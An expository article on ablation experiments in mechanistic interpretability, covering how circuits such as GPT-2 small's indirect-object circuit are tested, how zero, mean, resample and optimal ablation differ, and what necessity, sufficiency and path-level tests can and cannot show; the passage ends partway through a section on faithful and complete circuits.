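# Ablation experiments as evidence that a circuit drives a model's behaviour: controls, variance and what the results prove

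## What it means to say that a circuit drives a behaviour

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that researchers hold responsible for one particular behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence correctly. Ablation experiments test such claims by overwriting the internal signals of chosen parts while the network runs and measuring how the behaviour changes. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) liken the method to lesion studies in neuroscience, where a deficit after damage to a brain region counts as evidence that the region helps to produce the lost behaviour. The experiments belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained network computes by studying its internal parts.

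An artificial network is much easier to study with lesions than a brain, because researchers can read and set every number in it exactly, undo the damage, and repeat the run as often as they like. It is harder to say what a result means, because "this circuit drives that behaviour" covers several claims that need quite different evidence.

### The parts of a language model

A model of the GPT family receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To do this, it computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change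 the probabilities, so a logit on its own has no absolute scale. The difference between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities, so a difference of 3.56 makes one token about 35 times as probable as the other. Many circuit studies measure behaviour by this logit difference, taking the correct token's logit minus that of a chosen wrong token.

On the way from tokens to logits the model maintains one long vector of numbers for each token position, the residual stream. It begins as a learned code for the token and its position, and each layer then adds to it in two steps. For a layer with twelve attention heads, leaving out some rescaling, the steps are

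x′ = x + h₁ + h₂ + … + h₁₂

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

where x is the stream as it enters the layer and each h is the output of one head. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into logits.

An attention head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, extracts information from the stream at each, and adds the weighted mix to the current position's stream. The head is said to "attend to" the positions with large weights. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes moving information between tokens as the fundamental action of a head, and shows that the heads in one layer work independently and add up their results. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer treats each position separately, so only attention heads can carry a fact about one word to another word's position. The MLP layer multiplies the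 vector at each position by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to get the activations of its neurons, and maps these back with a second matrix. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all, and is far smaller than current models.

Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so the input to any component is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of earlier components. We can therefore draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one that reads its output. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) call this the factorised view and contrast it with the simpler residual view, in which nodes just add to a common stream. Both views describe the same computation, but they permit different interventions. If an experimenter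 changes a node's output, everything downstream receives the change, whereas if the experimenter changes a single edge, only one receiver gets the altered signal.

### Circuits and ablations in exact terms

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's graph that is responsible for some behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) is stricter and requires a circuit to fully recreate the model's input-output behaviour on its own, so a set of heads that reproduces only most of a behaviour does not count. Miller and colleagues more cautiously describe a subgraph alleged to implement a behaviour. Their wording is the most useful for judging experiments because it keeps the definition separate from the evidence. In this sense, a circuit is a set of components claimed to produce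 the behaviour, and its complement is the rest of the model.

An ablation has a compact notation:

M(x | do(a = a′))

Here x is the prompt, a is the activation of some component, and a′ is the value that the experimenter writes in its place. The model runs on x as usual until it computes a, then replaces that value with a′ and continues, so every later component works from the altered signal. The experimenter compares the output with M(x), the output of the intact model. The *do* comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality and marks a value set from outside. The experimenter sets the value instead of collecting prompts on which a happens to equal a′, because that would mix the effect of the component with the effects of whatever in those prompts gave it that value. Ablating a circuit means applying this operation to every a in C, and ablating the complement means applying it to every a outside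 C.

The notation is accurate only if a is the component's activation, and in practice it may not be. Standard code for GPT-2 places the outputs of a layer's heads side by side and passes them through one shared matrix, which mixes them. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing program that "removed" a head by zeroing a head-sized slice after the mixing, where each number already contains contributions from all the heads. On a simple copying task, the effects from that program correlated at only 0.057 with those from zeroing the correct slice before the mixing. The two versions' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

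### The indirect-object task and its circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model concerns prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, intact GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the indirect object and the subject ("John"), and it gave the indirect object the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The mean probability of the right name was only 49%. The logit difference compares only the two names, so it doesn't measure the remaining probability, which is spread over the whole vocabulary.

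Three steps are enough to do the task: find all the names so far, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 attention heads in seven classes carry out these steps.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
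| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that copy to signal the repetition by a second route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", pick up the repetition signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
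| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are out of action |

This circuit's share of the model depends on what one counts. Its 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144. But most of them matter at only one position in the sentence, and the circuit is 1.1% of the total if one counts pairs of a head and a token position, as Wang and colleagues do.

### Six claims of rising strength

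F is the mean logit difference. F(M) is its value in the intact model M, F(M∖C) is its value after ablating the circuit C, and F(C) is its value after ablating the rest of the model. "Circuit C drives behaviour B" may mean any of six things.

The weakest claim is that C *contributes* to B, meaning that ablating C shifts F, in either direction, by more than chance variation would. Ablating the negative name movers raises the logit difference, so these heads contribute to the behaviour by weakening it, though few people would say they drive it.

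A stronger claim is that C is *necessary*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) briefly defines a component as necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. Here, that means F(M∖C) falls to about zero, where neither name has an advantage, or below. Many components pass this test without being of much interest. Wang and colleagues found that ablating the first MLP layer alone reverses the sign of the logit difference, but an MLP layer cannot move information between positions, so it could not identify by itself which name occurs twice.

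Calling C *sufficient* means that the behaviour survives when the experimenter ablates everything else, so that F(C) stays close to F(M). In this test, the 26 heads retained 87% of the intact model's logit difference. However, Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers running, so strictly the result is for the 26 heads together with every MLP layer. Neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other. If a model computes the same answer along two separate routes, each route is sufficient and neither is necessary.

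*Understanding AI from the Inside* gives a different test of sufficiency, the interchange intervention, as the standard one. It starts from a run on a prompt without the relevant information, writes in C's activations from a run that has it, and checks whether the behaviour appears. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) applies this test to heads at the last token position of the same task and finds a smallest sufficient set of three S-inhibition heads. No single head scored above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466, against a threshold of 0.9. The three-head and 26-head results need not contradict each other, because the meaning of "sufficient" depends on the test. In an interchange, the rest of the model still works, including the name movers, so the three heads only have to deliver the decisive signal. When the complement is ablated, the circuit has to do all the attention work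 itself.

The fourth claim, that C is *specific* to B, needs a second task. Damaging a component that serves all kinds of text will harm the indirect-object task along with everything else, and measurements on indirect-object prompts alone can't reveal this. In Huang's corrected ablations, the five heads selected on the copying task had a clear effect on fresh copying examples, far larger than that of randomly drawn heads. But it remained uncertain whether ablating them harmed copying more than arithmetic (p = 0.078), and the evidence weakened in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). Huang ranks causal claims in five ascending levels (correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role) and places the GPT-2 result at the third, intervention effect.

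*Causal dominance* is the claim that C accounts for most of B and that no other part of the model matters as much. Establishing it requires measuring the effects of other components and comparing them with C's. A large drop in B after ablating C is not enough, because several separate sets of components can each account for more than half of B by this measure. In the circuit above, information passes from duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads to name movers. In any such chain, ablating one group may remove most of the behaviour.

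The last claim is that C works by the *stated algorithm*. Geiger and colleagues point out that ablation can show whether a model uses something but does not characterise how. Wang and colleagues therefore also used other kinds of experiment. In one, they replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with output from altered sentences, in which the position of the repeated name, its identity or both were reversed. Reversing the position changed the mean logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99. Reversing both changed it to −3.16, so that the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". Because the exchange produced the wrong name that the algorithm predicts, it is evidence about what the heads' output carries, whereas deleting the output could only have shown that it matters.

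The six are ordered by ambition, but a circuit can pass a later test and fail an earlier one. The tests that rely on ablation also share a limit. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort evidence by Pearl's three levels (association, intervention, counterfactual) and put ablation on the second. It supports the claim that this ablation changes the model's behaviour on the prompts tested, but not yet the claim that the circuit is *the* mechanism, because other explanations may fit the same result. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) likewise treats necessity and sufficiency as relative to the interventions and contexts tried, and cites a case in which an intervention changed the model's answer through a previously dormant route.

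Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should state what has to be true for an effect to identify a mechanism. For experiments that overwrite activations, they list three assumptions: the chosen components cover all the causal routes, the intervention activates no dormant ones, and the metric measures the property of interest. None of the 30 papers in their larger audit had a section devoted to such assumptions, but the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could have missed one. A smaller audit of ten papers, which did search the main texts, also found none, though six of the ten discussed their assumptions in part.

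### Three meanings of "baseline"

Each of these claims rests on a comparison with something usually called a "baseline". The word has three meanings in ablation work, and a single experiment can involve all three. Suppose researchers claim that five heads make a model prefer "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". They ablate the five heads, first by replacing each head's activation with its average and then, as a check, by replacing it with zeros. They also do the same to five other heads from the same layers.

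| Run | Logit difference, averages written in | Logit difference, zeros written in |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Five circuit heads ablated | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Five other heads ablated | 3.6 | 1.5 |

The first row is the intact model, from which each drop is measured. The averages and zeros are replacement values. The last row is the control ablation, which shows how much this kind of damage affects the model in general. Suppose researchers report that they "changed the baseline from averages to zeros and the effect over baseline grew". The claim is true relative to the intact model, since the drop rises from 3.0 to 3.8, but false relative to the control ablation. The circuit heads' drop exceeds the control's by 2.6 with averages but by only 1.3 with zeros, because zeros do a good deal of harm wherever they are used.

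Published work uses "baseline" with the same ambiguity. In Huang's formula for the effect of a head, the word refers to the intact model, but elsewhere in the paper "baselines" are randomly drawn heads. Geiger and colleagues use "baseline value" for a reference activation, typically zero, in a related method called integrated gradients. This is closest to the sense of a replacement value. Wang and colleagues label the intact model's 3.55 "baseline" and also use the word in a fourth sense, for a simpler alternative circuit that they compare with their own.

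## What is put in place of the removed activation

Ablating a component means replacing its activation with another value. In the invented example above, switching from averages to zeros halved the circuit heads' lead over the control heads, for the same heads and prompts. Researchers use five main kinds of replacement value, which differ in how much information they remove and how far they move the model from its usual activations.

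In the table, a(x) is the component's activation on prompt x, and R is a reference set of prompts that the experimenter chooses.

| Ablation | What the experimenter writes in | Deletes | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | All the component's information, including its average output | Nothing |
| Mean | μ, the average of a(r) over all prompts r in R | What varies across R | What is constant across R |
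| Resample | a(r) for a single prompt r from R | What sets x apart from r | What x and r share, plus facts about r |
| Gaussian noise | e(x) + z in place of a token's embedding e(x), with z drawn from N(0, 9Σ) | Part of what identifies the token | The rest |
| Optimal | a*, the constant that minimises expected loss | What varies from prompt to prompt | Whatever fixed signal serves the task best |

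In each coordinate, the noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings. Huang's audit showed that an attention head's replacement value has to go in before the model mixes that layer's heads together.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an activation into two parts, a(x) = μ + δ(x), where μ is the reference mean and δ(x) is the variation around it. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). Removing the mean can matter because later components may depend on it as a fixed offset. Wang and colleagues suggest this is one reason zero ablation gave them noisy results, and they note that zero is an arbitrary value.

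Zero ablation and mean ablation can both give later neurons values that never occur in the intact model. Suppose that one number in a head's output, a, is 6 when a name has occurred before and 4 when it hasn't, equally often, and that a later neuron computes (a − 5)². In the intact model, the neuron's value is always 1. Zero ablation changes it to 25, and mean ablation, which sets a to 5, changes it to 0. Resampling sets a to 4 or 6, so the neuron stays at 1. Mean ablation also doesn't give the average result of many resamplings, because applying a non-linear function to an average is different from averaging the function's outputs.

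Resampling has the drawback of bringing in information from another prompt. Miller and colleagues studied a circuit in Pythia 2.8B for recalling which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it picked the right sport about a third of the time, which is chance level. When they resampled from prompts about athletes in a different sport, accuracy fell to 0%, because the new activations pushed the model towards the other sport.

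In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call the loss of information about x *deletion* and the insertion of misleading information *spoofing*. Spoofing may make the model treat x as a different prompt, as with the athletes, or produce a mixture of signals that never arose in training. The drop in performance after an ablation combines both effects, but only the part due to deletion measures how much the model needed the component's information.

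### Noise on the embeddings

Instead of changing the component directly, the experimenter can add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of chosen input tokens, such as "The Eiffel Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". This alters every later activation that depends on those embeddings. The noise is large compared with the natural spread of embeddings, so it can take the model well outside its usual range. It doesn't remove all the original information, because it is added to the embedding rather than replacing it.

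Li and Janson therefore class noise as a *partial* ablation. In a *total* ablation, the replacement value is statistically independent of x, as with zeros, a fixed mean, the optimal constant or an activation from a randomly drawn prompt. Resampling becomes partial if the experimenter pairs each prompt with an altered copy of itself, because the copy shares most of its words with the original. This is often called counterfactual ablation. The shared words also limit spoofing, because most of the new activation agrees with the rest of the prompt. However, someone has to devise a suitable alteration for every task, and some tasks may not have one.

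### Choosing the reference set for the indirect-object task

A description of mean ablation is incomplete without the prompts used to compute the mean. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences built from the same templates as their indirect-object sentences, but with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Peter went to the store, Laura gave a drink to". Because no name is repeated, these sentences have no single right answer.

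The choice of sentences to average over matters for the duplicate-token heads, which signal that a name is repeated. Every indirect-object sentence repeats a name, so this signal is constant across the task. If Wang and colleagues had averaged over the task's own sentences, the mean would have lost the names' identities but kept the signal, and the supposedly ablated heads would still have supplied part of the solution. Ablating the circuit would then have done too little harm, and when the experimenters ablated the rest of the model instead, any duplicate detectors outside the circuit would still have helped the circuit. The three-name sentences don't repeat a name, so their mean lacks this signal.

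They also computed a separate mean for each template, because the fifth token may be a name in one template and a verb in another, and an average over both would match neither. With separate means, an ablated head still carries the grammatical information for its position.

The number of sentences averaged also matters. Miller and colleagues report that the original means came from around seven examples per template, and that the circuit's measured faithfulness rises steadily as the reference set grows. This is probably because an average over a few sentences retains traces of their particular names, so using it as a replacement adds misleading information as well as removing the original information.

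### Damage from unusual activations

Taking every value from a real prompt does not guarantee a realistic state, because the combination may be new. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this with a simple geometric case. Suppose that the natural activations for some class of prompts fill a disc of radius r. One prompt's activation lies at (r, 0) from the centre and another's at (0, r), both on the edge. Copying the first coordinate of the former into the latter gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

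√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

This lies outside the disc. The same thing eventually happens with any shape except a box whose sides run parallel to the axes. Grant and colleagues also found shifts away from the natural distribution in three common intervention methods.

Some of these shifts are harmless. If the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the shift v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and nothing downstream changes. The dangerous shifts are those that activate a normally dormant pathway. The model may then behave exactly as the hypothesis predicts, but by a route that the intact model doesn't use.

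This danger appears to be rare for the gentler methods. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) examined successful interventions in unmodified models and found that, for every model and task, at most 0.8% of them depended on downstream activity outside its normal range. That figure covers full patching (which writes in activations from another prompt), shifts along a difference of means, and swaps within a learned subspace. The result is reassuring about resampling, but zero ablation and heavy noise are harsher and could have a higher share.

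Researchers can also check for damage in their own experiments. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares activations before and after each intervention by their cosine similarity (how closely their directions match) and the ratio of their lengths. Interventions at one token position markedly changed Gemma 3's expressed confidence. Interventions at the next position moved the activations about as far but had a very different effect, so general disruption is a poor explanation for the result. This comparison is more useful than a fixed limit on distance because nobody knows at what distance damage begins. However, two shifts of equal size can still differ in direction, and therefore in how much damage they do.

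### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson start from a question: what is the best performance that the model could have achieved on the task without this component? Their answer is to replace the activation with the constant

a* = argmin over c of E[ L( M(x | do(a = c)), M(x) ) ]

Here E averages over the task's prompts, and the loss L measures how much the ablated model's output differs from the intact model's. There is no formula for a*, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

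No total ablation can yield a lower expected loss than the optimal constant. If the replacement value is random but independent of x, its expected loss is a weighted average of the losses from individual constants, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it. Any extra loss from another total method is therefore due to spoofing, since the optimal constant carries no more information about x than that method's replacement value does.

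In GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, this excess was large. For the median attention head or MLP layer, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resampling and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation. By this measure, most of a typical component's apparent importance came from the replacement value rather than the missing information. Li and Janson also ranked the components by importance under each method. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and only 0.590 for zero ablation.

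Circuits also look better under optimal ablation. With 1,000 edges left intact, the best circuits Li and Janson found had 32% lower loss under optimal ablation than under counterfactual ablation, and 88% lower than under resampling. They also report that the circuit Wang and colleagues found by hand is close to the best possible for its size under optimal ablation, where its loss could be cut by only 29%. Under the other methods, an automatic search found smaller circuits with 84–85% lower loss. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation because a circuit based on close study of the mechanism probably contains the important parts. The argument has some force, but it assumes that the hand-made circuit is right, which is what an ablation experiment is supposed to test.

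Optimal ablation fits its constant on the task's own prompts, so the constant can encode any information they all share. That includes the signal that a name is repeated, which Wang and colleagues deliberately removed. Optimal ablation therefore measures the importance of information that varies within the task, and may understate a component's importance when it supplies a signal that every prompt requires.

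Li and Janson also compared their method with Gaussian noise in a larger model, GPT-2-XL. They hid the subject of factual prompts like the one about the Eiffel Tower, restored the normal activations of a few layers, and measured how much of the lost probability of the right answer came back. At the last token, restoring the best window of five attention layers recovered 42.6% when a fitted constant hid the subject and 20.2% when noise did. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The higher peak is partly a result of how Li and Janson chose the constant, which was fitted to make restoration work as well as possible. The constant's low figures for the middle layers are more convincing, because the fitting would have tended to raise them too.

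### A compiled model in which the choice changes the circuit

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model, so it is hard to tell which ablation gives a misleading result. Tracr avoids this problem by compiling a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so the circuit is known in advance. One Tracr model reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are x's. For the string y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

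The model has two layers, but it uses only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's single attention head. The head receives two relevant edges, one from the MLP and one directly from the input. Miller and colleagues inspected the program and found that the model uses the direct edge only for the position of each token. The identity of each character must therefore reach the head through the MLP.

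Suppose an experimenter resamples the direct edge from the string z, w, w, y, x. Changing the tokens does not change their positions, so the edge still carries the same positional information and the output stays the same. The experimenter would conclude that the edge is not part of the circuit. Zero ablation, on the same model and prompts, removes the positional information and makes the output wrong, so the experimenter would conclude that it is.

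Conmy and colleagues had earlier used this model and another Tracr model to test three algorithms that search for circuits automatically. The algorithms used resampling or an approximation to it, but Conmy and colleagues scored them against the "true" circuits needed under zero ablation. None of the three fully recovered those circuits. Miller and colleagues rescored the algorithms against the edges needed under resampling, and also changed two of them to ablate edges instead of whole nodes. All three then recovered both circuits perfectly. Miller and colleagues made the two changes together, so the replacement value doesn't account for the whole improvement, but an algorithm that resamples could never have found the positional edge.

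### Is there one right ablation?

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not by itself determine a best circuit, because the ablation partly defines the task. In the Tracr model, researchers have to decide whether working out the positions is part of the task. In the indirect-object task, they have to decide whether the circuit should include whatever makes the model expect a name at all. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if it should, and means over the three-name sentences if the question is how the model picks the right name once it is going to produce one. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) make the same point about counterfactual prompts in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. If the altered prompt swaps a name for a random one, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name.

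One can reply that these examples show the opposite, because in each of them a sufficiently precise question determines one correct ablation. A researcher who wants to know everything needed to produce the behaviour from scratch should replace the activation with zeros, and that choice is not arbitrary. On this view, the ablation doesn't define the task, and the choice of ablation is left open only when the task is described vaguely.

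Both positions require researchers to state their question before choosing a method, but the question has to be more precise than the reply suggests. Suppose a researcher asks how well the indirect-object circuit works without the information that varies across the three-name sentences. That question is fairly exact, but it still permits either a mean over those sentences or a resampled activation. Miller and colleagues found that resampling gave the circuit systematically lower scores when they ablated whole heads (p = 0.00001), although the difference was not significant when they ablated edges. To choose between the two, a researcher must also decide whether harm from misleading information counts as part of the effect. Li and Janson decide this by asking for the best performance possible without the component, which has a unique answer. The Tracr example shows that researchers can reasonably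 ask other questions.

### How much the choice matters in practice

Several recent experiments suggest that when ablating a few components has a large effect, the effect stays large whether the activations are replaced with zeros or with means. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ablated circuits for six tasks in five models using each method. For circuits made of heads and MLP layers, the accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.97, and the main conclusions held under both. For circuits made of single neurons, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how they found the circuit. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating five heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on the GSM8K mathematics problems by 40.6 with zeros and 36.3 with means. The standard deviations across four samples of the data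 were 6.8 and 5.9, so the difference between the two drops could easily be noise.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found no difference between zero, mean and prompt-by-prompt replacement. In its task, the prompt's examples teach the model to give sums that are too large by one. With any of these methods applied to the chosen heads, the model never gave the off-by-one answer and always gave the ordinary sum. This is good evidence that the heads matter, but results of exactly 0% and 100% can hide differences between the methods.

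*Thinking Sparks!* relied on zero ablation because mean ablation often failed to separate one group of heads from another in pilot experiments. It treats a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal. This caution is appropriate because much of a zero-ablation effect can be spoofing.

The choice also affects which circuit a search finds. Mueller and colleagues ran one search algorithm with three replacement values and scored each circuit by how far its behaviour was from the intact model's. A score of 0 is perfect, and random circuits in GPT-2 small scored 0.75. On the indirect-object task in that model, circuits found with counterfactual values scored 0.03, those found with means 0.29 and those found with optimal constants 0.30. However, Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring also used counterfactual ablation, which favours circuits found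 in the same way. The advantage disappeared in a model they trained to contain a known circuit. On a scale where 1 is perfect recovery, counterfactual values scored 0.73, optimal constants 0.77 and means 0.78. In the protein model ESM-3, *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four ways of constructing the counterfactual input and concluded that the choice affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism it revealed.

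Results differ most between replacement values when experimenters ablate nearly everything. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used activations from altered prompts to find circuits for completing the documentation of Python functions, then tested some of those circuits with mean activations instead. Accuracy fell to 0.00 for circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. This pattern is consistent with results becoming more sensitive to the replacement value as more edges are ablated. It also fits the view of Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, that zero, mean and resample ablations are uncalibrated doses on a single scale. Testing a second replacement value is therefore useful when a researcher ablates five heads, and nearly indispensable when they ablate everything outside the circuit.

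## Removing the circuit and keeping only the circuit

Ablating five heads tests a different claim about them than ablating everything except those five. Researchers can also run either experiment in reverse, by starting from a prompt on which the behaviour is absent and writing in activations that might bring it back, which gives four designs.

The reverse experiments need a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which is similar but lacks something the behaviour depends on. For the indirect-object task, the corrupted prompt could be the same sentence with three unrelated names. *Restoring* a component means writing its activation from the clean prompt into a run on the corrupted prompt, as in an interchange intervention.

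| Prompt | Intervention | Result if the circuit is right | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ablate the circuit | The behaviour disappears | Necessity |
| Clean | Ablate the complement | The behaviour survives | Sufficiency |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | The behaviour returns | Sufficiency |
| Corrupted | Restore the complement | The behaviour stays absent | Necessity |

Restoring only the complement provides evidence about necessity. If the behaviour returns, the model can apparently produce it without the circuit's clean activations. According to Miller and colleagues, four of seven earlier studies ablated the complement and the other three restored the circuit, so all seven tested sufficiency.

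Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, tested whether a circuit in GPT-2 Medium was necessary and sufficient for completing syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They mean-ablated the circuit's heads to test necessity, and all the other heads to test sufficiency. They report that the circuit passed both tests for every unconditionally valid type of syllogism on which the model was at least 60% accurate. However, they call a circuit necessary if ablating it lowers performance, which is a much weaker condition than the behaviour disappearing.

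As with replacement values, the choice of corrupted prompt matters, because the experiment can't detect a component that behaves the same way on the original and corrupted prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) therefore recommends confirming a circuit with corrupted prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

### How restored activations leak signal

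Restoring the circuit and ablating everything outside it both test sufficiency, but restoring is the easier test to pass. Heimersheim and Nanda show why with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit for "Prize" in response to the two words together.

Suppose a researcher wrongly believes the neuron is the whole circuit. They run the model on two random words, restore the neuron's clean activation, and the model predicts "Prize". The neuron passes this test because its clean activation already reflects the head's output. If the researcher instead runs the model on "Nobel Peace" and ablates everything except the neuron, the neuron no longer receives "Nobel" from the head and doesn't activate, which shows that the proposed circuit is missing the head.

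A restored activation generally includes whatever every earlier component contributed to it on the clean prompt. Restoring a cross-section of the circuit is therefore enough to bring the behaviour back, which is how three S-inhibition heads could pass an interchange test on a task that involves many more heads. Later components outside the circuit also use the restored activation and may do some of the remaining computation, and the experimenter will credit the circuit with the result.

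Ablating the complement blocks both kinds of leak, because each outside component keeps its replacement value whatever input it receives. Restoring the complement creates a different leak, because the circuit's components are still running and can receive clean signal from restored components in earlier layers. The circuit may then produce the behaviour again, which makes a correct circuit appear unnecessary.

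### Nodes, edges and paths

Even when the experimenter ablates the complement, signal can travel along connections that the circuit doesn't include, if the ablation acts on whole components. Consider a network with two steps, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running total, as in a transformer:

y = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The output of f₀ appears twice, as an input to f₁ and as a direct contribution to y. *Node ablation* of f₀ replaces both, while *edge ablation* of the connection from f₀ to f₁ replaces only the first. Let f₀(x) = 2x, f₁(u) = u² and x = 1. The intact output is then 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. Replacing with zero gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 under node ablation and 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 under edge ablation.

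*Path ablation* targets a whole chain from input to output. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, define it by giving each path its own copy of the input:

y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Setting x₃ to a corrupted input while the other copies stay clean ablates only the path through f₀ and then f₁. In this small network, the result is the same as ablating the edge with a corrupted activation, because only one path uses that edge. In larger networks, listing paths lets researchers specify hypotheses that they can't specify by listing edges. Suppose that heads A and B both feed an MLP layer, which feeds heads D and E, and a researcher thinks that A matters only to D and B only to E. A circuit with all four edges also allows A to influence E, but a list of paths can exclude that.

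Search methods such as the one in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) usually work with nodes or edges. In that method, the experimenter starts at the output, finds the incoming edges that matter, and repeats the process for the components those edges come from. Testing every path is rarely practical. At each of GPT-2 small's twelve layers, a path can go through one of twelve heads or none, and then through the MLP layer or around it. That gives 26¹² paths, or about 10¹⁷, before counting token positions.

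Researchers can still test particular paths. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) examines prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the next two digits should be above 17. One of its tests corrupts two paths together. Both run from the eleventh attention layer through the eleventh MLP layer to the logits, but one also passes through the twelfth and last MLP layer on the way.

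Stating a hypothesis as a set of paths makes it more exact and so easier to refute. In a two-layer model without MLP layers, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction, in which a previous-token head helps a later head find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. On their scale, 0% means doing no better than assuming the induction heads don't matter, and 100% means matching the intact model's loss on every token. The paths in the standard account explained only 28.2%. A revised set, which also let the relevant tokens reach the induction heads through other first-layer heads, explained 48.6%.

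Wang and colleagues found the indirect-object circuit with a simpler form of path ablation, which measures the direct effect of one head on a chosen receiver:

1. Record all activations on the original sentence.
2. Record them again on a version with three unrelated names.
3. Run the original sentence with every head frozen at its original activation, except the head under test, which gets its three-name activation. Record what reaches the receiver.
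4. Run the original sentence normally, but give the receiver the recorded input.

The other heads are frozen in the third run, so none of them can pass the change on. The MLP layers still respond to it, so they count as part of the direct route. When the receiver was the final residual stream, just before the logits, three heads produced the largest drops in the logit difference, and these were labelled the name movers.

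Wang and colleagues had traced connections, but they tested the finished circuit by ablating whole heads. That test leaves every connection among the 26 heads intact, including any that their diagram omits. If a duplicate-token head sent useful information straight to a name mover, bypassing the S-inhibition heads, that connection would still improve the circuit's score. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend using edge ablation to test a circuit specified as edges, and their own edge-level tests gave a markedly different score.

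The same reasoning applies to token positions. If a circuit includes a head at only one position, the complement includes that head at every other position. Miller and colleagues note that the researchers who found a circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions specified positions but ignored them when evaluating it. When Miller and colleagues also ablated the circuit's heads at the unlisted positions, the circuit scored low, which suggests that those heads matter at those positions too.

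### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

A circuit can pass a sufficiency test while missing half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that runs two identical, separate routes, C₁ and C₂, and succeeds if either one works. If the logit difference is 4 when the model succeeds and 0 when it fails, keeping only C₁ still gives 4, so C₁ passes even though it leaves out C₂, which the model also uses.

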